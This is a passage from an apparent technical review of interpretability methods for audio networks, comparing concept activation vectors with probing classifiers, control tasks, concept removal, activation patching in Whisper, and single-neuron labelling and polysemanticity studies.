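The two embeddings are identical, so no classifier can separate them, whether its boundary is flat or curved. More clips wouldn't help. The order exists in the layer, but averaging removes it before the analyst fits the CAV.

A network avoids this problem if its frame activations include information about what came before. Suppose the layer has a third channel that measures how much the first number has risen since the previous frame and outputs zero if it has fallen. If the channel's output for the first frame is set to zero, it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the rising figure, an average of 0.75, and only zeros for the falling figure. The averages now differ, so a CAV can represent the direction of the melody.

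The context has to distinguish earlier frames from later ones. A filter that gives equal weight to the previous and next frames would again produce the same activations in reverse order when the input is reversed. Attention without information about position would do the same, but the transformers in AST, HuBERT and Whisper receive this information. The context must also cover enough time, since a layer that covers only part of a note can't represent the interval to the next one. Even then, the network may not have learned to represent the direction in a way that remains after averaging.

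The analyst can test whether pooled activations preserve the order of notes by synthesising the same notes in their original and reversed order and comparing the activations. Playing a recording backwards isn't a good substitute, because it also reverses the attack and decay of each note. If the activations for the two orders differ no more than those for two performances of the same figure, they probably don't preserve the order.

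She can then average the first and second halves separately and join the results. The rising figure becomes (1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 1.5) and the falling one (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5), which a linear classifier can separate. But the vector now depends on when the figure starts, so she should cut every clip to begin at the same point in the figure.

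## Concept vectors compared with probing classifiers

The linear classifier that produces a CAV is a probe, so a probing study and a CAV study can train the same classifier on the same clips. A probing study reports the classifier's accuracy, while TCAV combines the classifier's direction with a gradient. Probing researchers have developed several controls for interpreting high accuracy, and most would also improve a CAV study.

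### The same weights, used differently

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trace CAVs back to Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to each layer of a network to see how information about its classes develops with depth. Kim and colleagues replaced the network's own classes with concepts that an analyst defines with examples. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the original TCAV software fits a linear SVM by default. Mean-difference CAVs are an exception because computing them doesn't require training a classifier.

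A probe with its own hidden layer does not provide a CAV, because the direction that raises its score fastest varies from clip to clip. A linear probe with several classes has one weight vector per class, and the CAV that separates class $i$ from class $j$ is the difference $w_i - w_j$. Many probing studies rescale every channel to a standard deviation of 1 before training the probe. To get a CAV in the network's units, the analyst then has to divide each weight by its channel's original standard deviation.

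Accuracy and sensitivity can disagree completely. Suppose the first number in a layer's activation is 2 for every clip with vibrato and 0 for every clip without it, and the second number is unrelated to vibrato. The probe $a_1 - 1$ labels every clip correctly, and its CAV is (1, 0). If the classical logit is $a_2 + 3$, its gradient is (0, 1), and the concept sensitivity is

$$(1, 0) \cdot (0, 1) = 0$$

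Clips at (2, 5) and (0, 5) both have a classical logit of 8. The layer encodes vibrato perfectly, but the classical score does not depend on it.

A CAV fitted to a limited number of clips will rarely be exactly (1, 0). If it is (0.995, 0.1), the sensitivity is 0.1 for every clip and the TCAV score is 1. A different set of negative clips might give (0.995, −0.1) and a score of 0. When the tilt is random, the scores average about 0.5 over many fits, and the significance test correctly finds no effect. But if a confound makes the tilt positive in every fit, all the scores are 1. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate and the TCAV score can be 1 even when the network's output doesn't depend on the concept.

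A concept can also strongly affect the output even when a probe barely detects it. Suppose vibrato raises $a_1$ by only 0.2, and other properties of the clips make it vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe then classifies only about 54% of clips correctly. But if the logit's gradient is (10, 0), vibrato still raises the logit by 2.

The two methods also place different demands on the classifier. With few clips and many dimensions, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one is found. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Adam, a very common algorithm, produces noticeably different weights from a maximum-margin solution. The difference may hardly matter to a probing study if the accuracies are similar, but it changes the CAV.

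### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised something that recurs in the data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens with probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The probes worked on activations from ELMo, a language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

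| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but more than 20 points of memorisation. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, so being linear doesn't prevent a CAV from memorising.

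An audio version needs something that recurs across clips as words do across sentences, such as singers. Suppose an analyst has 20 clips from each of 40 singers, half of whom sing with vibrato. For the control task she tosses a coin for each singer and gives all of that singer's clips the resulting label. Testing both tasks on new clips from the same singers, she might find:

| Layer | Vibrato | Random label per singer | Selectivity |
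|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 58% | 32 |

Layer 3 has the higher accuracy, but a classifier could reach most of that accuracy by recognising the singers, so layer 9 is the better place to fit a vibrato CAV. Hewitt and Liang found a milder reversal in ELMo, where the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the second but 5.4 points less selective.

If the analyst puts different singers in the training and test sets, no probe can predict the random labels, and the control accuracy drops to about 50%. Selectivity then provides no information beyond the accuracy. Splitting by singer is simpler than using the control task and usually better. The control task is for data where the recurring items can't be divided between the training and test sets, such as synthetic music made with a handful of instruments.

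The term "control task" has since become looser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If each clip's label is assigned independently, even a probe with enormous capacity will score at chance on new clips, because their labels are unpredictable. This check can still catch duplicates shared by the training and test sets, or a mistaken estimate of chance performance. For continuous properties such as tempo, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a useful formula, 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled values. A tempo probe that is off by 6 beats per minute, compared with 30 after shuffling, would score 0.8.

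*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, uses a control that seems particularly well suited to CAVs. Its probes could predict labels from a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. In audio, the analyst could shuffle vibrato labels within each instrument. Suppose 90% of the violin clips and 10% of the flute clips have vibrato. A classifier that detects only violins will be right 90% of the time on both the real and the shuffled labels. If the real probe scores 91%, it has learned almost nothing about vibrato beyond its correlation with the instrument. The analyst can also compute TCAV scores using the weights of a classifier trained on the shuffled labels. If these match the scores for the real CAV, the instrument could explain them.

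Low selectivity may be due to the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. It reached 74.5% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the reverse. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on a random task, since the representation may supply the information needed to solve it. In the singer example, 88% accuracy on the control task shows that singers are easy to recognise from layer 3, which may still encode vibrato.

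### Untrained networks and acoustic features

Some information in a network's activations was already easy to read in the sound. To find out how much training contributed, researchers can fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, or to one that has barely begun training. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and the similar speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and saved copies from the 100th update onwards. These are the scores at the best layer, measured as F1, which combines how many of a probe's detections are right with how many cases it finds:

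| Property | Both models, 100 updates | HuBERT, end | wav2vec 2.0, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Boundary between phonemes | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Position of the stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

A score of 0.76 means different things in the first two rows. Training produced most of HuBERT's phoneme score, whereas the boundary score was nearly as high after 100 updates, probably because the spectrum changes abruptly at many boundaries. A CAV study could report the same comparison for its classifiers. TCAV scores from an untrained genre network would be of little use, though, because its "jazz" logit is not yet related to jazz.

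A baseline that takes less compute trains the probe on standard acoustic measurements instead of the network's activations. Wei, Freeman and colleagues built SynTheory, a synthetic dataset for probing music generators, in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024). Each of its seven parts varies one concept and holds most other things constant. The notes, for instance, cover 12 pitch classes in nine octaves on 92 instruments. They fed four-second clips to Jukebox and three sizes of MusicGen, averaged each layer's activations over time, and trained probes with a hidden layer of 512 units. For the baseline, they used mel-spectrograms, the energy in each pitch class (chroma) and a compact description of the spectrum's shape.

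| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen, small | Acoustic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.972 |
| Chord types | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The tempo scores are R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, and the others are accuracies. Guessing would give between 5% and 25%, but the acoustic features in the last column are a stronger baseline. Small MusicGen does no better than this baseline on notes, intervals, scales and chord types, so the evidence of musical knowledge there is much weaker than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The generators have a clearer advantage over the acoustic features for progressions and time signatures,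 which unfold over time. The larger versions of MusicGen averaged 0.914 and 0.929, below the baseline.

Small differences in this table mean little. The researchers tried many probe settings for the acoustic features but only one for the generators, and they picked the generators' best layer for each concept. For tempo, the probe had to predict speeds outside its training range, but they don't describe a similar test for other concepts, such as holding out particular instruments. And since the generators' probes weren't linear, a CAV might not work equally well.

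A CAV that classifies chord types no better than the baseline of acoustic features may still affect a generator's output, because a network can rely heavily on information that was easy to extract from the spectrogram.

Researchers can also limit how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Training on fewer examples helped in the part-of-speech task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, did not reliably help. Tanibata and colleagues repeated their phoneme test with a linear probe and found the same best layers. A CAV has only one weight vector, but on a flattened layer that vector can contain hundreds of thousands of weights, so pooling is an effective way to limit memorisation.

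### Removing the probed information

To test whether a network needs the information that a probe has found, an analyst can remove it and run the remaining layers. The simplest method sets every clip's position along the concept direction to the average:

$$a' = a - \bigl((a - \mu) \cdot \hat{v}\bigr)\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\hat{v}$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1. In the first example of this section, suppose $\mu$ is (1, 5). Removing vibrato moves a clip at (2, 7) to (1, 7) and a clip at (0, 3) to (1, 3). The probe now gives every clip a score of zero, but the classical logit, $a_2 + 3$, stays the same. If the logit had been $a_1 + a_2$, it would have dropped from 9 to 8 for the first clip.

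The choice of vector also affects how much of the concept is removed. In the earlier hum example, the activation was $(c + n, n)$, with $c$ for vibrato and $n$ for hum. Removing the classifier's direction, (1, −1), leaves both channels equal to $n + c/2$, apart from a constant shift. Clips with vibrato still average half a unit higher, so a new probe could recover some of the concept. Removing the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only the hum. The analyst should therefore train a new probe after the removal, and check how the effect on the output compares with the effect of removing a random direction.

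Unlike TCAV, concept removal measures how much the network's output changes without the concept. It also works with outputs that have no class logit, such as the number of errors in a transcript. But if the layer's representations of vibrato and the singer's gender overlap, removing vibrato will also erase some of the gender information.

### What layer-wise probing has found

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) studies Google's Gemma-4-12B. Most language models that accept sound use a separate speech encoder. Gemma-4-12B instead applies a single linear step to 40-millisecond pieces of waveform, so its own 48 layers do nearly all the processing. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer using 4,620 sentences from TIMIT, a collection of American English read aloud.

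| Property | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Loudness (R²) | 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Speaker (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Voiced or unvoiced (F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Speaker's gender (F1) | 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Which of 57 speech sounds (F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Acoustic properties are easiest to decode from early layers, and speech sounds from somewhat later ones. The exact order is less certain because many layers score almost as well as the best one. Probes for speech sounds score only 0.04 on the input to the first layer, so the network's own processing makes this information accessible. Dialect region is hard to decode from any layer, with a best F1 of 0.25.

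A CAV for a particular vowel would be much more likely to work at layer 11 than at layer 48. A gender CAV would work at almost any layer, though Rahul and colleagues say their results don't establish that the network uses this information.

The best layer also depends on how the analyst defines the concept. In the fully trained HuBERT, Tanibata and colleagues predicted pitch in hertz best from layer 1, and pitch relative to the speaker's own range best from layer 7. An analyst who wants a CAV for "high voice" should decide which kind of pitch she means before choosing a layer.

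The layer where a concept is easiest to decode can depend on how the model was trained. HuBERT's training has two stages, each starting from a new network. The first network learns to predict categories based on acoustic measurements, and the second learns to predict categories based on the first network's activations. After the same number of updates, phonemes were easiest to decode from layer 5 in the first network and layer 9 in the second. A layer that works for one encoder may therefore be a poor choice for another with the same architecture.

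Gautam compared six tasks across three convolutional networks (VGGish, CLAP and MobileNetV3) and an AST. In the convolutional networks, note names were easiest to recognise in early layers, while genre and the number of speakers needed deeper ones. The AST showed a similar but weaker progression, and its accuracy at counting speakers hardly changed with depth. Cutting every clip to one second made the more abstract tasks level off earlier but didn't change the general order. Although Gautam mentions linear probes in the thesis's summary, at least some of the layer-by-layer accuracies come from a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a clip according to the most similar training clips. This method has no weight vector, so the best layer for a CAV may be different.

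*Composing General Audio Representation by Fusing Multilayer Features of a Pre-trained Model* (2022) found that the best layer depends on the task. In VGGish, another convolutional network and AST, late layers did best on everyday sounds and musical genres, while middle layers did best on the other tasks, including speaker recognition. VGGish averaged 47.2% over nine tasks, and combining its layers 10 and 15 raised the average to 71.3%.

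A probe meant to detect an abstract property can rely on features of the recordings instead. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) found that, for several models, probes trained on Bible recordings in one language beat a baseline from the speech encoder WavLM, but no self-supervised model beat it in the multilingual and leave-one-out tests. The paper suggests that the single-language probes benefited from regularities in the speaker and the recording channel. A CAV for "sentences about travel" fitted to one narrator's recordings would have the same weakness.

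### Probes and interventions in speech recognition

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026) combined probing with tests of what information a network uses. They studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives sound through Whisper's encoder. Linear probes on the encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25 and distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22. When asked for the speaker's gender, Qwen2-Audio answered correctly 87.8% of the time. Some information in the encoder evidently doesn't reach the answer, although the probe had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled examples.

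They also trained probes to predict from Whisper's decoder whether a transcript was free of errors or badly wrong. The best probe, at layer 22, was 93.4% accurate, compared with 87.8% at layer 20 and 90.0% at layer 25. With only about 100 test clips, the standard error is more than two percentage points, so layer 22 may not actually be better than the others. A warning system only needs the probe to predict bad transcripts, whether or not the decoder uses the same information.

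Another set of probes distinguished categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6% at the last encoder layer. The researchers conclude that the encoder represents meaning. However, if the same words occur in the training and test clips, a probe can memorise that "apple" and "pear" belong together. A control task that assigns each word to one of two categories at random would make the conclusion more convincing, because it would measure how accurate a probe can be through memorisation alone.

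The logit lens needs no trained classifier. It multiplies a decoder layer's activation by the matrix that normally converts the final activation into word scores:

$$z = E\,r$$

Here $r$ is the activation and each row of $E$ is the direction for one token, which is a word or part of a word. These rows resemble concept vectors that come with the network, but they exist only for tokens in its vocabulary, so there is no row for "Welsh accent". On average, the probability of the token that the model eventually output stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply.

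Glazer and colleagues devised a similar test for the encoder by sending its intermediate activations directly to the decoder. Up to layer 22, Whisper mostly produced empty text or punctuation, even though probes could identify accents almost perfectly from layer 22 activations. A probe can be trained on any layer, but the decoder was trained only on the output of the last one.

The researchers used activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with the one recorded for a different sound, to find out what the transcript depends on. They synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" instead of the expected "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Replacing activations with those for white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of these cases, and patching the encoder alone could do so in 130. The researchers take this as evidence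 that the encoder already favours likely words. But they tried every component, and almost any disturbance might change which of two similar words Whisper writes. Counting how often the same patches make correct words wrong would show how specific the effect is.

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the researchers collected 102 clips that tend to cause this. Intervening at layer 23 on the decoder's cross-attention, through which it reads the encoder's output, stopped 76% of the repetitions, and intervening at layer 18 stopped another 13%. The same interventions on the decoder's other main components had no measurable effect. A probe might have detected repetition at many layers without identifying these two as the ones where intervening stops it.

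### When to use which method

A probe is better for finding where a network represents a concept, studying an encoder with no class score, or building a detector. It can also be nonlinear, for example by including a hidden layer, if a linear boundary fails. TCAV is better for testing whether a particular class score depends on a concept, provided that the classifier behind the CAV is accurate and passes the controls above. If the analyst can run the later layers, removing the concept or patching activations gives more direct evidence than either method.

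Probes also make it easier to compare networks. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) points out that two networks may represent the same information in rotated spaces. If the second network rotates every activation by 90 degrees, a CAV of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, although both classifiers give every clip the same score.

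No known study runs both TCAV and a separate probing analysis with these controls on the same audio network. Foscarin and colleagues report classifier accuracies and TCAV scores, but their network takes piano rolls as input, not audio. *ConceptCaps* tests a genre network that takes audio as input, but it reports no classifier accuracies. Labroo and colleagues come closest in their study of spoken-English graders, which measures both how easily a classifier recovers a concept and how well the CAV aligns with the gradient of the grade.

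Gautam's genre network would suit this comparison because it already has instrument probes at many layers and measurements of the effects of adding and subtracting the instrument vectors. Computing TCAV scores for the same instruments at the same layers would show whether the probes or the gradients better predict which vectors change the genre.

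## Concept vectors compared with the analysis of single neurons

CAVs and probes can only find concepts for which someone has collected examples. In neuron analysis, a researcher starts with one neuron, finds the sounds that activate it most, and then looks for a name for what they share. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to test, but it is often hard to tell whether the name is right.

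### From a neuron to a name

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Run a large, varied collection of clips through the network and record the neuron's activation for each clip.
2. Pick out the clips with the highest activations, and perhaps those with the lowest for contrast.
3. Listen to them, or have a captioning model describe them, and propose a name for what they share.
4. Test the name on new clips. Those that fit it should excite the neuron, and the others should not.
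5. Set the neuron's output to zero and check whether the network gets worse at the tasks the name suggests.

Suppose the clips that most excite a neuron are a fire engine's siren, a howling dog, a slide guitar and a person asking a question. Their captions would have little in common, but the pitch glides in all four. To test whether "gliding pitch" is a good name for the neuron, the analyst can synthesise gliding and steady tones and check whether only the gliding ones excite it. Without this test, she knows only that the name fits the four clips she has already heard.

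Each neuron is one axis of the activation space, whereas a CAV can point anywhere in it. If $e_j$ is the direction with a 1 for neuron $j$ and 0 for every other neuron, any CAV is a weighted sum of these axes:

$$v = \sum_j v_j\, e_j$$

The vibrato CAV from the six-clip example, (0.95, 0.32), lies close to the first neuron's axis. For a CAV of length 1, the quantity $1/\sum_j v_j^4$ estimates how many neurons the vector is spread over. It equals 1 for a single neuron and 512 for a CAV with equal weights on 512 neurons. For the vibrato CAV, it is about 1.2, so studying the first neuron alone would reveal most of the same direction.

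Individual axes matter more in some layers than in others. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning useful properties with single neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no such function applied to its axes. Rotating that space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give nearly the same network, so there is little reason to expect a single axis there to be meaningful.

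### Describing neurons automatically

Early studies of single neurons in speech networks still started from labelled properties. In 2021, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali trained probes for speaker, language and recording-channel properties on several speech networks, then used the probes' weights to rank the neurons. They found that many neurons carried redundant information and that some ranked highly for more than one property.

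Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) automated the reversed procedure in *AND* (Audio Network Dissection). They studied an AST and two versions of BEATs, a transformer that learned from audio without human labels. All three recognised the 50 everyday sounds in ESC-50. The researchers fine-tuned every layer of one BEATs version on these sounds and trained only the final linear layer of the other.

An audio-language model first captions every clip. To choose a neuron's label from a fixed list, the method compares the neuron's activations with how well each label fits each caption:

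$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \text{sim}(u, q_c), \qquad q_{c,i} = t(c) \cdot t(d_i)$$

Here $u$ lists the neuron's activation for every clip, $d_i$ is the caption of clip $i$, $t$ is a text encoder, and sim measures the similarity between two lists. A neuron gets the label "siren" if it is most active for the clips whose captions are closest to that word. The method can also work without a list of candidate labels. A language model summarises what the captions of the clips that activate the neuron most have in common. The software then deletes any point that also appears in the summary for the clips that activate it least, which removes remarks that apply to every clip, such as "the sound is clear".

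Each neuron in the output layer scores a known class, so its label can be checked. The list-based method labelled all 50 output neurons correctly in the AST, 76% in the fine-tuned BEATs and 58% in the frozen one. Using CLAP to compare sound and text directly, instead of using captions, gave 96%, 74% and 46% in the same three models. Output neurons are the easiest case, though, because they were trained to separate the same 50 classes used as labels, on the same dataset used to excite them.

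Hidden neurons have no correct labels to check descriptions against, so people had to judge the descriptions. Wu and colleagues first tried online workers, but found the results unsatisfactory and rated the descriptions of 120 AST neurons themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the free summaries averaged 3.49 and the labels from a list 3.24. These scores are middling, even though the raters had a stake in the method. The failed attempt with online workers suggests that untrained listeners struggle to say what five clips have in common.

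Switching neurons off provides a more objective test. For each class in turn, Wu and colleagues silenced every neuron whose description mentioned that class and measured the change in the network's confidence:

| Network | How they chose neurons | Average number silenced | Change for the target class | Change for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | At random | 3,000 | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| | Label from the list | 3,317 | −7.18 | −7.41 |
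| | Word in the summary | 2,808 | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| Fine-tuned BEATs | At random | 3,000 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| | Label from the list | 2,765 | −0.53 | −0.57 |
| | Word in the summary | 2,677 | −2.00 | −0.51 |
| Frozen BEATs | At random | 3,000 | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| | Label from the list | 2,765 | −0.48 | −0.58 |
| | Word in the summary | 2,906 | −0.65 | −0.55 |

The result was clearest in the fine-tuned BEATs, where silencing neurons whose summaries mentioned a class lowered confidence in that class about four times as much as in the others. In the AST, the same method was selective, but silencing random neurons lowered confidence in the target class even more. The chosen neurons therefore weren't unusually important to their class, although silencing them did less damage to other classes. Silencing neurons according to labels from the list had no selective effect in any network, even though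 the same labelling method had labelled the AST's output neurons perfectly, so success on output neurons is evidently a poor predictor of success on hidden ones.

Wu and colleagues also silenced neurons according to the adjectives in the neurons' summaries. Silencing neurons with many basic adjectives ("high-pitched", "high-quality", "clear" and "loud") reduced the AST's accuracy more than silencing neurons with many abstract ones, such as "dramatic". They conclude that the network relies on combinations of basic acoustic features. But silencing the "basic" neurons reduced accuracy only slightly more than silencing random ones, so the abstract adjectives may simply mark neurons that matter less than average.

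### Neurons that respond to certain classes

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, skip the captions and use dataset labels instead. They studied M2D, a general-purpose audio encoder that learned by predicting hidden parts of its input. It has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For every neuron $n$ and class $c$, they computed $P_{n,c}$, the share of the class's clips for which the neuron's activation is positive. They then measured how evenly the neuron responds across classes:

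$$H_n = -\sum_{c} p_{n,c} \ln p_{n,c}, \qquad p_{n,c} = \frac{P_{n,c}}{\sum_{c'} P_{n,c'}}$$

If a neuron is active for 80% of jazz clips, 10% of classical clips and 10% of rock clips, $H_n$ is 0.64. If it is active equally often for all three genres, $H_n$ is 1.10. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest $H_n$ on most datasets and the lowest 2% on two, then assigned each neuron to the classes for which it was active most often.

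Kawamura and colleagues compared M2D with a network of the same design trained on labelled sounds. Across eight datasets, almost every class had at least one neuron specific to it in M2D, compared with 87% of classes in the supervised network. In a speech dataset divided by the speaker's gender and nationality, the supervised network had such neurons for only 49% of the groups. M2D also had nearly twice as many of these neurons per class (102 against 55). They suggest that this wide coverage helps M2D handle new tasks.

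The supervised network's lower count might mean that its neurons are more specific, not that it has fewer useful ones. One percent of 36,864 neurons is about 369. M2D had an average of 199 neurons for each of six languages, or 1,195 in total, so the average neuron must count as specific to about three of the six. The supervised network averaged 107 per language, or about 1.7 languages per neuron if the filters kept a similar number of neurons. The method always keeps a fixed percentage, so it would also find "class-specific" neurons in an untrained network. Running it on one would give the coverage figures a baseline.

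The overlap between datasets is more convincing. In M2D, the neurons for speakers of one gender in one dataset overlapped mainly with those for the same gender in another, although nobody had trained the encoder on gender. Neurons for low and high octaves also matched across two sets of synthesiser notes. Everyday sounds matched less well. The "cough" neurons overlapped more with the other dataset's neurons for dogs than with its neurons for coughs, and the "train" neurons overlapped more with those for wind, perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind.

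Kawamura and colleagues then silenced small groups of neurons and tested a linear classifier on the encoder's output. Silencing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness made the classifier worse at recognising both emotions, while silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Silencing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz instead made the classifier better at recognising country and pop, and the researchers report no drop for classical or jazz. They suggest that the classifier had relied on these neurons too heavily. Silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing, so the shared neurons do affect the output, but the experiment doesn't show that recognising classical music or jazz depends on them.

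Even 26 neurons are a very small part of the network, and redundancy may hide the effect of losing them. *Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs* therefore works with clusters of neurons instead of single ones. It traces classes of music and speech to clusters within a layer of CLAP's convolutional audio encoder and scores how much each cluster helps to distinguish its class. The method needs only a few thousand clips. Like a CAV, a cluster can capture a concept that several neurons share, but it only identifies the neurons and doesn't assign them weights.

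### Logical names for 32 neurons

Das and Hitzler label neurons with short logical expressions. Their genre network receives 57 measurements of each three-second segment, and they turned eight of these into pairs of tags. A segment is "Soft" if its average energy is in the lowest quarter of the training data and "Loud" if it is in the highest quarter. Another pair, "Dark" and "Bright", describes the spectrum's centre of mass.

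For each of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the researchers collected segments that produced at least 60% of the neuron's maximum activation and others that produced at most 20%. The program DL-Learner then searched for a combination of tags that fits the first group and excludes the second, such as "Bright and not Rich". The researchers confirmed this combination as the neuron's name only if at least half of the new segments that matched it reached the 60% level.

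Nine of the 32 names passed, and a statistical test on further segments supported seven of them. In a second network, which recognises musical instruments, ten names passed and nine had statistical support. Das and Hitzler conclude that several hidden neurons can be associated with meaningful acoustic concepts.

This conclusion is limited because the tags come from the same measurements that the network receives. A neuron whose activation simply rises as average energy falls would be named "Soft" and pass every test, although the network had merely copied one of its inputs. A network that takes in a waveform would at least have to compute the energy itself. The names are better understood as short, approximate rules linking each neuron to the network's inputs. Such rules can still be useful, and it is informative that most neurons didn't fit one, perhaps because they depend on the 49 measurements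 without tags. But the procedure might name just as many neurons in a network with random weights, so that comparison would show whether training contributed anything.

Several neurons can also share a name. "Crisp and Soft" was the best name for three neurons in the genre network, and the matching segments excited them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

These percentages are based on ten segments per neuron, so a rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The statistical tests seem to have used equally small groups, since their most extreme result is exactly what you get when all ten segments in one group score higher than all ten in another. Such results can be unstable. For example, 70% of matching segments excited a neuron named "Crisp and Smooth" in the first check, but in the second its activations for matching and non-matching segments did not differ significantly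 (p = 0.56). With a Bonferroni correction for the number of names tested, only four names in the genre network and three in the instrument network remain significant.

The genre network's 94% accuracy may be inflated as well. The tracks in GTZAN last 30 seconds, so each yields about ten segments. Das and Hitzler put 70% of the segments in the training set and 15% each in the validation and test sets, but don't mention keeping segments of the same track together. If the split was random, the chance that a test segment had none of the other nine segments from its track in the training set is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. The network could then do well partly by recognising tracks. This doesn't directly undermine the genre neurons' names, because they checked those on a different music collection. But they checked the instrument neurons on other excerpts from the same dataset, IRMAS, which often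 contains several excerpts from one recording.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

Naming a neuron only works if it responds to one kind of thing. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated concepts. Suppose laughter moves a layer's activation by (1, 1) and a siren moves it by (1, −1). The first neuron's activation rises for both sounds, so the clips that excite it will be a mixture of the two. A CAV in the direction (1, 1) responds to laughter but not to sirens, because the two movements are at right angles.

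If a third concept is added to the two-dimensional space, the three directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If the network spaces them 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, and a step towards one concept is partly a step away from the other two. A network is said to use superposition when it represents more concepts than it has neurons, with directions that overlap slightly. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the example with only laughter and sirens. Choosing a better direction for a CAV solves the problem when two concepts lie at an angle to the axes, but it can't remove overlap caused by superposition.

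Wu and colleagues estimated how common such neurons are in audio networks. They sorted the sentences in their captions into 11 groups by meaning and called a neuron interpretable if at least four of the captions for the clips that activated it most shared a group. The share of uninterpretable neurons fell towards the output in the AST and stayed about the same across layers in the frozen BEATs. The fine-tuned BEATs showed a pattern between the two. The researchers conclude that training on labels narrows what neurons respond to, while self-supervised training leaves them polysemantic. However, the measure depends on what the captions describe. The gliding-pitch neuron described earlier would count as uninterpretable, because its captions would mention a siren, a dog, a guitar and a voice.

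### Are most neurons simpler than they look?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes analysts have often made this kind of mistake. In October 2026 he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cammarata had helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons with a famous example from the image network InceptionV1, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car.

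He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" and to encoded web addresses, a mix that seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

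Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts "neuron poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range. He estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz notes that the models and the standards of success both changed, so these figures don't measure a single improvement from 1.7% to 90%.

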